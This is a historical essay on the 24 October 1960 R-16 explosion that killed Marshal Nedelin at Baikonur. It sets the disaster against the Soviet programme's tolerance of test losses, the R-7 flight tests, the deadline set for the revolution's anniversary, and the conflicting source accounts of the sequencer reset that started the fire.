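# The 1960 Nedelin catastrophe and the Soviet missile programme's tolerance of test losses

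## Two ways to develop a missile, and the Soviet programme in 1960

On 24 October 1960 an R-16, a new Soviet missile meant to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, exploded on its pad at the Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan, half an hour before its scheduled first launch. The fire killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile troops, and dozens of the engineers and soldiers working around the missile. The government told the public that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and the Soviet press gave no true account of the accident until 1989.

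Missile engineers of that period saw a test loss, meaning a rocket destroyed in a test whether or not anyone is hurt, as a normal part of the work and a source of information. The R-16 loss was different because so many people were near the pad. Siddiqi (2000) puts the number at about 200 in *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA. Technicians had been repairing the rocket with its tanks full, on the orders of the commission in charge.

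### Flying first, or searching first

American engineers call the older way of developing a dangerous machine "fly-fix-fly". The developers operate the machine, find out what fails, repair it and operate the machine again. The Soviet Vostok spacecraft, which would later carry the first human into orbit, went through a typical round of this in December 1960. On 1 December a prototype was launched with two dogs aboard. Its braking engine fired too briefly, and a self-destruct charge blew up the craft because it was going to come down outside Soviet territory. Engineers traced the engine fault and launched another prototype three weeks later. This time an engine in the rocket's new third stage quit early, and the capsule came down in Siberia with its dogs alive. Examining the flight, the engineers found a fault they had not been looking for: the ejection seat had fired at the same moment as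 the hatch, instead of two and a half seconds later, and had struck the edge of the opening.

Hazard analysis works in the opposite order. Before a system operates, engineers look for the ways it could cause harm and for measures that would prevent that harm. Vostok's designers also did this on a small scale when they asked what would happen to a cosmonaut if the braking engine failed and left the craft stranded in orbit. One answer was that the cosmonaut would need air for many days, so the designer of the life-support system had to run his new air conditioning unit through a full thirteen-day test on the ground. A complete hazard analysis asks the same kind of question about every part of the system and every stage of its handling, including the hours on the pad.

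A test flight exposes faults that no analyst imagined, but only by letting them happen, which endangers anyone nearby. Analysis can protect people from the very first trial, but only against dangers that somebody has thought of, and it takes time before the first flight. A programme can use both methods. The American air force, which also lost missiles in their silos, began requiring hazard analysis from its contractors in the same decade.

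A programme that tolerates losses may be accepting the loss of hardware, time or people. Losing hardware means paying for another rocket. Losing time means waiting while engineers look for the cause of a failure, even under pressure from a rival or a leader. Risking people means letting them stand where a known danger can reach them. The managers of Vostok were ready to lose spacecraft. They disliked delay because they wanted to put a man in orbit before the American Mercury programme did, but after the December failures they gave up the early date and asked for two more flights without a crew. They would not put a cosmonaut on an unproven craft, where failure was, in Siddiqi's words, "an unacceptable outcome".

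The R-16 had sprung a propellant leak on the pad. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, a reconstruction by the space historian Anatoly Zak, draining the rocket would have made it useless for another launch attempt. The commission decided to keep the rocket and kept people beside it. A greater willingness to write it off would have saved lives that day, so it is not quite right to blame the deaths on the Soviet programme's carelessness with rockets.

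### Who did what

Soviet design bureaux, each led by a chief designer, developed missiles or their main systems. Sergei Korolev's bureau had produced the R-7, the world's first intercontinental missile and the rocket that launched Sputnik. Mikhail Yangel's bureau developed the R-16, with engines from Valentin Glushko's bureau and a control system from Boris Konoplev's bureau in Kharkov. The bureaux also competed with one another. Korolev was developing a new missile, the R-9, and Glushko was building engines for that too.

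Projects began with a decree from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. Leonid Brezhnev, a secretary of the Central Committee, was nominally in charge of missiles and space, and Dmitry Ustinov chaired the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw the arms industry. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Party and the government, often dealt with the chief designers himself.

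The customer was the military. In December 1959 Khrushchev created a new branch of the armed forces, the Strategic Rocket Forces, over considerable opposition in the Ministry of Defence, and gave it every ballistic missile in the country. Its first commander was Nedelin, a 57-year-old artillery officer who had overseen the purchase of Soviet missiles for years. The new service also took over the directorate that handled launches, so the organisation that would fire the R-16 in a war also helped to test it. The tests took place at Baikonur, which the CIA called Tyuratam, on a range under Major General Konstantin Gerchik.

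For each new missile, the government set up a State Commission, a temporary body of officials, officers and designers that ran the tests and approved each launch. Khrushchev personally signed the membership list for the R-16 commission. The commission met on 3 October 1960 to review the ground test results, approve the launch personnel and set the launch date.

Nedelin chaired the commission that decided whether the R-16 was ready, and he also commanded the force that was waiting for it. This arrangement had some advantages. A commander who will have to rely on a weapon has good reason to refuse a bad one, and a marshal can settle a quarrel between chief designers. Korolev thought highly of Nedelin, reportedly calling him a principled and demanding customer on quality control and delivery dates. But those two demands conflict once a missile is in trouble, and with Nedelin as chairman, nobody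 on the commission could easily oppose him in favour of quality.

The list of eighteen members that RussianSpaceWeb reproduces supports this. Yangel, Gerchik and a senior defence-industry official were Nedelin's deputies; the rest were chief designers and their deputies, officials from the supervising ministries and more officers. Judging by their titles, all of them came from organisations that were building the missile, supervising its builders or preparing to use it. None had the job of looking for dangers and stopping work if they found one. Under the range's safety rules, everyone not needed for fuelling should have left the pad. Gerchik was responsible for the range, but he was also Nedelin's subordinate, and neither he nor the officer directly in charge of R-16 testing felt able to enforce those rules on the marshal.

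Nedelin also chaired the State Commission for Vostok. In September 1960 he and other officials signed the proposal to send a man into space, and the project's managers were telling every factory that a cosmonaut's life depended on its work. He was therefore familiar with the idea of protecting a cosmonaut from a machine that might fail, but nobody applied that idea to the technicians on the R-16 pad.

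### Liquid oxygen against "the devil's venom"

The R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. This combination gives a rocket a lot of thrust for each kilogram of propellant, which is why Korolev, whose real interest was space travel, preferred it all his life. It was inconvenient for a weapon because oxygen stays liquid only at about −180°C and steadily boils away in a rocket's tanks, so crews had to wait for a launch order before fuelling the missile. Siddiqi gives eight to ten hours for fuelling an R-7 in the best case, and an account from the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute gives more than twenty for the whole preparation of the improved R-7A. If the launch was then cancelled, the crew had to empty the missile on the pad within ten hours, which was dangerous.

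The R-7's launch pads were another weakness. The Ministry of Defence first proposed about fifty, but they were so large and expensive that it ended up with four. Reconnaissance aircraft could find them easily. In the memoir extracts printed in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*, Khrushchev compared the pad to a huge tabletop and recalled his worry that an enemy would destroy the missile before it could leave the ground. The R-7's warhead was also inaccurate. Some of these weaknesses were common at the time. *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles, 1959-2008* (Kristensen and Norris, 2009) describes the early missiles of both countries as large, inaccurate and exposed above ground. The long fuelling time, however, came from the R-7's propellant, and a different propellant could shorten it.

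The alternative was a pair of liquids that could be stored at ordinary temperatures, so crews could fuel the missile ahead of time and hold it ready. The R-16 used unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine as the fuel and red fuming nitric acid as the oxidiser, which supplies the oxygen for burning. The two liquids are hypergolic, meaning they ignite on contact without a spark, which allows simple engines that start reliably.

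The same properties made the R-16 dangerous to work on. Both liquids are poisonous, and the acid corrodes tanks and seals. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* mentions that an acid leak could produce a red cloud, from which American missile crews had orders to run for their lives. Because of corrosion, an R-16 could stay fuelled for only a few days at a time, which removed part of the propellants' advantage. The propellants were also hypergolic, meaning they ignited on contact. Kerosene and oxygen need an ignition source, but in a fuelled R-16 anything that brought fuel and acid together, such as a valve opening when it should not, was enough to start a fire.

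The Soviet leadership wanted the missile despite knowing its drawbacks. As early as August 1956 the Council of Defence, the leadership's top body for military affairs, decided to speed up work on missiles that did not need liquid oxygen. In May 1958 Khrushchev asked Korolev whether he could build one. Korolev said it was impossible, called the storable liquids "the devil's venom", and offered the R-9 instead, with faster pumps and specially chilled oxygen. Khrushchev sent for Glushko the next day. Glushko, who had favoured storable propellants since the 1930s, said it could be done and recommended Yangel, who agreed. Korolev then tried to get the acid-fuelled missile for his own bureau too, but Khrushchev cut him short.

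Khrushchev had little technical basis for choosing between them. He recalled in Time that when Korolev first showed the leaders a rocket, they "gawked" at it and did not believe it could fly. But he could judge which designer promised the weapon he wanted, and on military grounds he probably judged well. Korolev's approach also led to a usable weapon, but the R-9 entered service in 1965, four years after the R-16. The faster approach was more dangerous for the people who handled the missile, and there is no sign in these accounts of his talks with the designers that anyone raised that danger as a reason for stricter rules on the pad.

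### The balance in 1960

The Soviet Union had so few missiles that four years would have been a long time to wait. Siddiqi counts four R-7 pads. Two were at Baikonur, one of them used for space launches, and two were at a northern base near Mirny. The first northern pad went on alert in December 1959, but builders did not finish the second until 1961. The military pad at Baikonur had still not been confirmed as operational on 24 October 1960, when an officer named Yevgeny Ostashev took the papers to the R-16 pad for Nedelin to sign and died there.

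Going by those dates, the Soviet Union had one or two launch pads ready to fire an intercontinental missile in October 1960, and perhaps a third that it could have borrowed from the space programme. An American estimate from 1963, published by the U.S. State Department, puts the number of R-7 launchers at four, all at one complex. Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, said in an interview for the National Park Service's *Sergei Khrushchev* that he thought the country had about six missiles when his father met President Kennedy in 1961. All of these figures are far below what American intelligence had been predicting.

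The American force was far stronger. Sergei Khrushchev recalled that the Soviet Union was surrounded by American air bases and wanted a way to strike back, and he said the Americans were always ahead in the number and quality of their missiles. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, the Pentagon had marked 3,423 targets in the Soviet Union by the end of 1960. Sergei's father, Nikita, thought a handful of warheads was enough because he needed to be able to destroy the United States only once. That argument works only if the handful survives long enough to launch, which nobody could count on when the missile needed at least eight hours of fuelling on an open pad.

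In public, Khrushchev claimed much more. According to the CIA's *Recent Soviet Statements on ICBM capability* (1959), he told the Central Committee in November 1958 that production of intercontinental rockets "has been set up successfully". The first production R-7 flew three months later, and the armed forces did not accept the missile until January 1960. In October 1960, days before the R-16 was due to fly, he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union was producing rockets "like sausages that come out of an automatic machine", according to Time's *The Thunderer Departs*. One senior delegate called this a terrible picture of the arms race.

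Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, argue from Soviet archives that Khrushchev was convinced a nuclear war must never happen, and that he used threats to compete with the United States without one. If they are right, he was using the boast in place of missiles the Soviet Union did not yet have. That could work only until somebody counted the missiles, and the R-16 was supposed to make the boast true.

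According to RussianSpaceWeb, the marshal and the chief designer hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful launch by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. When the Council of Ministers first approved work on the R-16 in December 1956, it planned a first launch by June 1961. Nedelin's commission set the launch for 23 October 1960, almost eight months ahead of that original plan.

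## The R-7 flight tests, 1957 to 1960

Nedelin had already helped to run the tests of one intercontinental missile, Korolev's R-7. In 1957 he sat on its fourteen-member State Commission under Vasily Riabikov, who oversaw the missile industry. That summer the commission lost two rockets and failed to get another off the pad. In August an R-7 flew the length of the country, and in October another put Sputnik into orbit. Among Soviet missile programmes, the R-7 offers the strongest case that fly-fix-fly can work.

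### Testing before the first flight

The R-7 had a core rocket with four boosters attached around it, which engineers labelled with Russian letters. All five main engines started on the ground because the designers wanted to avoid lighting a large engine in the near-vacuum high above the Earth, as Siddiqi explains in *Iskusstvennyy sputnik zemli* (2007), an article on the launch of Sputnik. This also let engineers run the complete missile on a test stand.

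The R-7's core and boosters were fired together twice before the flight tests. *Memorandum from V. M. Riabikov and S. P. Korolev* (1957), a top-secret paper sent to Khrushchev in April, describes both firings. On 20 February the core ran for its full 283 seconds, but the boosters ran for only 20 of their 115 seconds as a precaution. On 30 March the core and boosters ran for their full times at full thrust. Riabikov and Korolev did not consider the missile ready for flight tests until after this second firing.

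Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, recalled that engineers had earlier test-fired the sections separately, modelled the control system, and tried out a test missile with the real launch structure at a factory in Leningrad. He spent days and nights on the electrical tests, which revealed many errors in the circuits and paperwork. This did not surprise him, because the missile had 32 combustion chambers.

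At the range, the crew rehearsed moving the missile to the pad and setting it upright. During the rehearsal, Nedelin ordered a test of the emergency alarm. It failed to sound, and he lost his temper with the officer responsible. According to Siddiqi, a sergeant on a cigarette break had left a switch in the wrong position. When the alarm did go off, the fire squad drenched the commission in its bunker. Further checks over the following week revealed a loose screw in the guidance system and a fault in the electrical supply.

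On the first flight, the commission therefore mainly wanted to see whether the missile would leave its new launch structure cleanly and whether the boosters would separate from the core. Korolev told his colleagues that he could not guarantee the missile's accuracy on the first launches.

### The summer of 1957

The first R-7 rose normally on the evening of 15 May. After 98 seconds one booster lost thrust and broke away, the missile veered off, and at 103 seconds an automatic system shut down the engines. The telemetry designer, Aleksei Bogomolov, kept shouting that all was well until almost 300 seconds after launch, because his receivers were still picking up signals.

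Telemetry, the measurements that a rocket radios to the ground, was of little use until engineers had processed it. Each R-7 carried three systems that transmitted more than 700 different measurements to receiving stations along the first 800 kilometres of the route and around the target in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast. The day after the launch, Riabikov, Nedelin and two colleagues told the Central Committee in *Report of V. M. Riabikov, M. I. Nedelin, K. N. Rudnev* (1957) that searchers had found two of the missile's five sections, 300 kilometres away. Engineers still had to process about 20 kilometres of film recordings before the commission would decide on the next launch.

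Both the film and the wreckage showed that kerosene had leaked from a high-pressure line in the booster and had been burning almost since lift-off. Before the next attempt, engineers fitted heat-deflecting shields in the missile's tail.

The second missile never flew. On 9, 10 and 11 June the automatic controls cancelled the launch at the last moment. Siddiqi blames a nitrogen valve that stayed closed, and then another valve in the wrong position. Chertok remembered a frozen oxygen valve and an incorrectly installed nitrogen valve. The crew drained the missile and took it back to the assembly building. Unlike the R-16 in 1960, it was still usable after draining. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile*, they tried to launch it again in March 1958, and that attempt also ended in a safe shutdown.

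The assembly error was the fault of Korolev's own bureau, and he tried to hide this. He usually obscured such problems with technical language or pressed another chief designer into admitting a mistake. Riabikov, the chairman, saw through it. Recordings can show that a valve was closed, but someone still has to accept responsibility for it. It helped that Riabikov did not work for any of the bureaux and could follow the technical argument.

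On 12 July the third missile took off, began to spin about its long axis, and broke up after 33 seconds. The pieces burned on the ground seven kilometres from the pad. Chertok traced the loss to a new control device, which the designers had added to steady the missile against this kind of rotation. A short circuit in the device sent a false command to the steering engines.

The fourth missile, which the crew had prepared with special care, flew on 21 August. Its engines, guidance and separation worked, and it carried its dummy warhead 6,500 kilometres to Kamchatka. The warhead broke up about ten kilometres above the ground. Siddiqi writes that some 500 men spent almost a week collecting its remains, though Chertok says nobody found any trace of it. On 7 September a fifth missile also flew well but lost its warhead.

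Of these faults, the warhead failure is the strongest argument for flight testing. Better inspection on the ground can catch a badly fitted valve or a short circuit, and perhaps a fuel leak. But according to Chertok, the stresses of re-entry exceeded all expectations, and the engineers had no test stand that could have shown them this. They had to build a new warhead container, and the first one to reach its impact area intact flew on 29 March 1958, seven months after the Soviet Union had announced that it had an intercontinental missile.

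While specialists worked on the warhead, Korolev proposed using the delay to launch a satellite, which did not have to survive re-entry. According to *Sputnik remembered* in The Space Review, his first deputy, Vasily Mishin, later explained that the launch would also provide more data on the rocket's powered flight. The public saw Sputnik as a complete success, but some of the flight data were alarming, and the engineers came away with a list of repairs. Chertok's Russian text, *Первый искусственный спутник Земли*, reports that in the recordings from 4 October, one booster engine reached full thrust less than a second before the controls would have cancelled the launch. Sixteen seconds into the flight, the system that regulated how the tanks emptied failed, and the core engine stopped a second early.

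### The record to the end of 1960

From May 1957 to December 1960, 54 rockets of the R-7 family left the pad and 23 failed. This count includes every version but leaves out attempts that ended on the pad. A launch counts as a failure if the rocket did not put its payload on the intended path. The 23 failures therefore exclude the two 1957 flights whose warheads broke up and the December 1960 flight whose Vostok prototype blew itself up after reaching orbit. They include the January 1959 launch of a probe that missed the Moon because of a guidance fault.

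| Version | Launches | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| R-7 missile | 26 | 9 |
| R-7A, the improved missile | 8 | 2 |
| Sputnik launchers | 4 | 1 |
| Moon rockets | 9 | 7 |
| Vostok launchers | 5 | 2 |
| Mars rockets | 2 | 2 |
| All | 54 | 23 |

The exact total is somewhat uncertain. RussianSpaceWeb dates the first flight of a missile from the production factory to 17 February 1959, but this count lists no launch on that date. It may be the flight listed here under 17 March.

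The basic missile became much more reliable over about two years. Six of its first ten flights failed, then three of the next six, and then none of the last ten. Fly-fix-fly testing is meant to produce this kind of improvement.

Six of the eight R-7 versions that flew in these years failed on their first flight, so experience with one version did not carry over well to the next. Some faults also came back. Vibration destroyed a satellite launcher in April 1958 and then two Moon rockets, in September and October. Between December 1958 and March 1959, three rockets failed because their engine pumps lost hydrogen peroxide. Each repeated loss means the engineers had not yet found the right repair or had not had time to make it.

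In April 1960 the Moon's position determined the launch dates, which left engineers almost no time to fix faults between flights. A Moon rocket failed on the 15th because the ground crew had not filled a kerosene tank completely. Another took off about 25 hours later, and a weak booster tore away at lift-off. The two faults were unrelated, so pausing to study the first might not have prevented the second.

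### Why the programme could afford the losses

The most practical reason for tolerating test losses was that another rocket was usually available. In July 1957 the third missile had already been waiting a month for launch, and by 1959 a factory in Kuibyshev was building R-7s in series. But Siddiqi notes in The Space Review that the R-7 cost far more than earlier missiles, and that losing one through a junior officer's negligence was unacceptable. Before the Sputnik launch, a captain collected signatures from the people responsible for each system, an old custom at military launches that had become more important with the R-7.

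The range lay in semi-desert, where a missile could fall 300 kilometres away without hitting a town. There were crews at the tracking stations along the route, but the July wreckage, which fell seven kilometres from the pad, would have been much more dangerous near a city.

Failures also caused the leadership no public embarrassment. Pravda's statement of 27 August, *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), mentioned only "successful tests". It did not mention the losses in May and July or the warhead. The commission likewise agreed to inform the press about Sputnik only after the satellite had completed one orbit, so a failed launch could have gone unannounced.

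Khrushchev knew about the failures but was patient. When he heard about the loss in May, he was silent for a while, and accepted that accidents were inevitable in such work. He had spoken to Korolev only once before the launch, and told his son that Korolev would call if he needed anything. But after the July failure, other senior officials criticised Korolev severely, and some talked of curtailing the programme. Korolev had been a prisoner under Stalin, and the state had still not formally cleared his name. He wrote to his wife that things were "very, very bad". Two lost rockets and one that would not start had put the R-7 in doubt, and a third loss in August might have ended the attempt to learn from failure.

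The last condition was that people took shelter or left the pad area before launch. Chertok watched over the first launch from a bunker eight metres underground and 200 metres from the pad, and other observers stood in trenches a kilometre away. For Sputnik, the crew cleared the area around the pad 15 minutes before launch. The bunker was meant to protect people from accidents like the one in April 1960, when a booster tore loose at lift-off.

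The shelter protected people during the launch but not during the hours of preparation. On 15 May 1957 the commission's secretary, Colonel Aleksandr Maksimov, noticed a large oxygen leak at the base of the missile. Korolev wanted him thrown off the pad for insubordination, then admitted the leak was real and apologised in front of the commission. Workers repaired the leak and carried on. About an hour before the Sputnik launch, Korolev sent two men to the top platform of the rocket for one more check, which Siddiqi considers unusual and probably quite dangerous. Leonid Voskresensky, the deputy who directed Korolev's launches, was known for solving problems at the pad and ignoring the rules when he did so.

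People had therefore worked beside loaded and sometimes leaking rockets well before the R-16. Even on the Sputnik timetable, people would have been near a rocket that exploded half an hour before launch. The R-7's propellants were, however, safer than the R-16's.

### Did success teach the programme to trust flight tests?

Korolev's colleagues clearly thought a flight could be useful even if it did not achieve its main aim. Participants recalled that after the failure in May, they congratulated him because the launch structure had survived and the missile had been stable in the first part of its flight. Mishin described the Sputnik launch as a source of flight data. These recollections fit one possible link between the R-7 and the R-16, which is that the success of Sputnik after earlier rocket losses may have led the R-7's managers to believe that flying was the quickest way to find faults.

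None of them, however, says he learned from the R-7 to rely on flights instead of ground tests. Anatoly Abramov, who was responsible for the launch complexes in Korolev's bureau, remembered that summer as the time when Korolev stopped looking for scapegoats and people realised they were dealing with a new level of complexity. The crew responded to the failures by checking more. Preparations for Sputnik went more slowly than usual, and Korolev told his engineers, "Nobody will hurry us," although he had just brought the launch forward by two days because he feared the Americans would get there first.

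The idea that success led the programme to trust flight testing too much is an inference from what it did later, and the evidence is mixed. The consecutive Moon launches of April 1960 support the idea, but the ground tests and the signatures count against it. It is also unclear how much any such lesson would have influenced the R-16, which came from a different bureau.

Some people worked on both the R-7 and the R-16, including Nedelin, Glushko and officers of the range. Lieutenant Colonel Yevgeny Ostashev, who died at the R-16's pad, had pressed the launch button for the first R-7 from the bunker.

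## The R-16 explosion of 24 October 1960

The first R-16 arrived at Baikonur in September 1960. Yangel had authorised its delivery with many technical problems still unsolved, and veterans of the range later agreed that it gave trouble from the first day of testing, 26 September. It exploded on the pad four weeks later.

Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from people who described them about thirty years later. Siddiqi's short account relies heavily on Soviet newspaper and magazine articles from 1989 and 1990. Zak's much longer account on RussianSpaceWeb draws on the recollections of General Gerchik, who was severely burned at the pad, and General Matrenin, who was in the launch bunker, and on memoirs by Chertok and Sergei Khrushchev. The Kyiv Polytechnic Institute published a third account, by O. S. Boltenko, who began serving at Baikonur in 1964 and had heard about the accident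 from a classmate stationed there in 1960.

Siddiqi and Zak both used Chertok's memoir, *Rockets and People*, so a detail they agree on may come from only one person. Chertok also worked for Korolev, Yangel's main rival.

### The anniversary deadline

Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) cites Chertok as saying that the first R-16 launch had a target date of July 1961. The work was already ahead of schedule when Nedelin decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the 43rd anniversary of the revolution. It is unclear how much of the eight-month difference was due to the earlier progress of Yangel's bureau and how much to Nedelin's deadline.

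The story of the anniversary appears in a CIA report (1963) as well as in late memoirs. The report describes a special effort to achieve a success in missile propulsion as a "gift" for the same anniversary, and it places Nedelin and many missile specialists at the test. It wrongly links the test to nuclear propulsion, so it is poor evidence about the missile itself. But the CIA had the anniversary story in March 1963, long before Soviet writers could publish anything about the accident or argue over who was to blame.

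The R-16's first flight had to take place before 7 November because the launch was to be a present for Khrushchev. The Soviet Union badly needed the missile, but a test flight in December would have delayed the finished weapon by a few weeks at most.

To meet the deadline, soldiers and civilian specialists tested the missile from morning until late in the evening, and factory workers modified it overnight, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. Nedelin reported to Khrushchev on the preparations every day. *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a post on a hobby rocketry forum, claims that by 24 October the workforce had worked for 72 hours without a break. That is probably an exaggeration, at least for the whole crew, because the managers stopped work for the night on 23 October.

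### An untried control system

Much of the trouble came from the missile's control system, which Konoplev's bureau had designed from scratch. A control system steers a missile in flight and switches its equipment on and off during launch preparations. On the R-16, a main distributor supplied electrical power to the missile's systems. A separate device, the programmed current distributor or sequencer, switched them on in a fixed order as it moved through a series of positions.

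Konoplev may not have been Yangel's first choice. According to *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, infighting among the design bureaux kept Yangel from engaging Nikolai Pilyugin, who had designed most of the major Soviet guidance systems. The post describes Konoplev as a brilliant inventor and radio expert who did not work very systematically. It says his equipment had little testing before engineers installed it in the R-16 and came with ambiguous instructions.

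A forum post is weak evidence for any of this. The story about Pilyugin is plausible because he belonged to the council of chief designers that had formed around Korolev. But Glushko and Viktor Kuznetsov also belonged to that council and both worked on the R-16, so membership alone did not keep a designer away from Yangel. Siddiqi has a higher opinion of Konoplev, whom he calls a talented engineer and a rising star of the Soviet missile programme.

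There is better evidence for faults in the system itself. According to RussianSpaceWeb, engineers at the range struggled with the new control system until the evening of 20 October, when they declared the tests in the assembly building complete. The missile left the building at eight the next morning and was on the pad at Site 41 an hour later.

### 23 October: the wrong membrane

The first checks on the pad went well, and on 23 October the crew filled the tanks. About 150 people, including Nedelin and Yangel, stayed at the pad during the fuelling. Around the time the crew finished, they noticed fuel leaking from the missile at about 145 drops a minute, probably less than ten millilitres. The technical managers decided the leak was acceptable if it was contained, and assigned soldiers from a chemical unit to contain it.

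The next step was to burst the membranes, the seals in the propellant lines that kept the fuel and the acid oxidiser away from the engines until launch. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, the crew were due to start at 18:00, an hour before the planned launch. Under the schedule, they were to burst the oxidiser membranes first, because that was less likely to cause a fire, and then the fuel membranes once they had confirmed that nothing was leaking.

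Because no instrument showed which membrane had burst, the testers leaned waist-deep into the dark tail compartment of the first stage and listened for the small explosive charges to fire. This was the normal procedure, so people would have been partly inside a fuelled missile even during a faultless countdown.

When the command to burst the second stage's oxidiser membrane was sent, the testers heard a bang much closer to them than the second stage. The control panel had burst a fuel membrane in the first stage instead. A few seconds later there was a bright flash beside one of the first-stage engines, and the compartment filled with the smell of burnt gunpowder. Explosive charges on that engine's valves had gone off without a command. Late that evening, engineers found a short circuit and melted insulation in wiring that ran through the main distributor. They would have to replace both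 the distributor and the charges.

Once the membrane burst, propellant could reach seals that were not meant to resist it for long. The missile would have become unusable after two days according to RussianSpaceWeb, or after 24 hours according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. The commission moved the launch to 19:00 on 24 October, about 25 hours after the membrane burst. If the limit was 24 hours, the new launch time already exceeded it, and any further delay threatened the missile. If it was two days, the commission could have waited until the evening of 25 October and still had a usable missile.

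The commission could also have abandoned the attempt and drained the tanks. Gerchik recalled that there was no procedure for draining an R-16, so the crew would have had to improvise with poisonous and corrosive liquids, which would also have been dangerous. According to the Kyiv account, the missile would then have had to go back to the factory to have its engines stripped and all its seals replaced. Preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month from 23 October, which would have delayed the launch until late November, after the anniversary.

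Accounts differ on who refused to drain the missile. Gerchik claimed that his team proposed draining it and removing it from the pad but was refused. According to some reports repeated by RussianSpaceWeb, Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* and Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster* also attribute the decision to Nedelin.

The Kyiv Polytechnic Institute describes the meeting differently. It says that the technical leadership, headed by Yangel, proposed replacing the charges on the pad with the tanks still full, and that the military agreed.

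These accounts may be compatible. The range officers may have asked to drain the missile while the designers offered to repair it, and Nedelin may have sided with the designers. In that case, he did not impose the repairs on reluctant engineers, or at least not on the senior ones. Siddiqi attributes the order to the State Commission as a whole, which would fit such a decision.

### 24 October: repairs beside full tanks

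Work resumed in the morning. Technicians had to replace the valve charges and the main distributor on a missile with full tanks and a burst membrane, on which charges had already fired at the wrong time. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, replacing the distributor with the missile in this state carried a greater risk, but the commission went ahead with the work.

The engineers no longer trusted the control panel to burst the right membranes, so they sensibly decided to do it by hand, with separate power supplies. At the commission's last meeting that afternoon, members heard that defects in the panel's design and manufacture had caused the previous evening's error. Konoplev himself was supervising the electrical checks from a bus parked on the pad.

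As the launch approached, the commission's members gathered on their wooden viewing terrace at a control station 800 metres away. When the crew announced another delay of thirty minutes, Nedelin demanded a car to the pad "to figure out what's going on", and his many subordinates followed him. Gerchik had a chair brought for the marshal, who sat down 15 to 20 metres from the missile.

Eyewitnesses said the Kremlin called Nedelin at least twice that day to ask when the R-16 would fly. RussianSpaceWeb names Khrushchev only as a possible caller. Nedelin was already reporting to Khrushchev every day, so the calls may have added to the pressure while giving Moscow little new information.

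To save time, the crew was now carrying out several tests and launch preparations at once, which made it harder for any one person to know the state of the whole missile. According to Aerospaceweb, the presence of so many powerful people also put the workers under great stress. If Gerchik remembered correctly, the crew lacked the only draft diagram of the missile's complicated electrical system because the engineer carrying it did not have permission to enter the pad. Some 200 other people were standing around the missile at the time.

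Siddiqi writes that the crew finished the repairs during the night and that everything went to plan until half an hour before launch. But the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute and RussianSpaceWeb describe work continuing on the 24th. Their versions are more detailed, and the extra delay that sent Nedelin to the pad is hard to explain if the preparations were going smoothly.

### How the second-stage engine started

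The second stage of the R-16 sat on top of the first, and its engine was meant to start high above the Earth, after the first stage had finished firing. On the pad, closed membranes held back the propellants and the stage had no battery power, so a command sent to the engine by mistake would have no effect. By the early evening of 24 October, the crew had removed both protections as part of its normal preparations.

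About an hour before the explosion, technicians burst the second stage's fuel membranes. The oxidiser membranes had also burst, and Chertok wrote that only one valve separated the propellants from the combustion chamber.

The crew had also switched on the batteries in both stages. According to one of RussianSpaceWeb's sources, this was done early because of concerns about how the batteries would work in the cold. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account, the batteries were installed an hour before launch because the schedule required it. With the batteries on, commands from the sequencer could reach working equipment.

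A series of tests had left the sequencer in the position it would normally reach after a launch, and someone had to return it to zero before the real countdown could continue. On its way back, it passed through a position that sent a command to open VO-8, the valve that controlled the start of the second-stage engine. Chertok explained that the designers had included this command as a backup in case the main system failed to start the engine in flight. The command would have had no effect with the batteries disconnected, but they were connected, so the valve opened and the fuel and acid met in the engine and ignited.

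Sources give two versions of how the reset came about. In RussianSpaceWeb's account, people in the command bunker noticed the wrong position only after the batteries were on. Sergei Khrushchev quoted a witness who had reportedly overheard someone in the bunker ask, "So should I move PTR to zero?" and someone else reply, "Go ahead." PTR was the Russian abbreviation for the sequencer. The exchange is well known, but it comes from an unnamed witness quoted in a memoir by Khrushchev, who was not in the bunker.

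In the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute version, the State Commission itself decided to reset the sequencer thirty minutes before launch to prevent false commands. Its members did not consider that the batteries would be connected by then, or that earlier operations had removed all the interlocks that should have prevented the second-stage engine from starting. The overheard conversation could fit this version too, since an operator might well ask for confirmation before performing a planned step.

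If the Kyiv version is right, the fatal action was a safety measure that senior designers and officers had approved that afternoon, which makes it harder to blame one tired operator. However, Boltenko was not a witness and does not name his source for the meeting. There is less doubt about the order of the steps. Resetting the sequencer before switching on the batteries could have prevented the fire, as the official investigators also concluded.

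Siddiqi blames the design, writing that the control system had no circuit to block false commands to the second stage. According to the Kyiv account, there were interlocks, but the crew had already removed them. Perhaps the interlocks covered only the earlier stages of preparation, and nothing protected the engine afterwards. According to NOVA, a bad wiring connection caused the ignition, but this sounds more like the short circuit of the previous evening.

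The engine started at 18:45. Its flame burned into the first stage below and ignited more than 120 tonnes of propellant. The fireball grew to up to 120 metres across. Some people on the service platforms could not get out of their safety harnesses, and some jumped into the flames. Others ran, but the tar surface was melting under their feet and a fence surrounded the pad. The explosions lasted about twenty seconds and the fire about two hours.

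In the bunker, Matrenin shouted to his men not to touch the main control panel, so that investigators could see how the switches had been set.

The three accounts also disagree on some smaller points:

| Point | Siddiqi | RussianSpaceWeb | Kyiv Polytechnic Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the delay on 23 October | A major propellant leak | Burst membrane, fired valve charges, failed distributor | Burst membrane, fired valve charges |
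| People near the missile | About 200 | About 250 | No figure |
| Time left before launch | 30 minutes | About 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First-stage tank hit first | Not specified | Fuel | Oxidiser |
| Where Yangel was | In a bunker | Outside the launch complex | In a smoking room |

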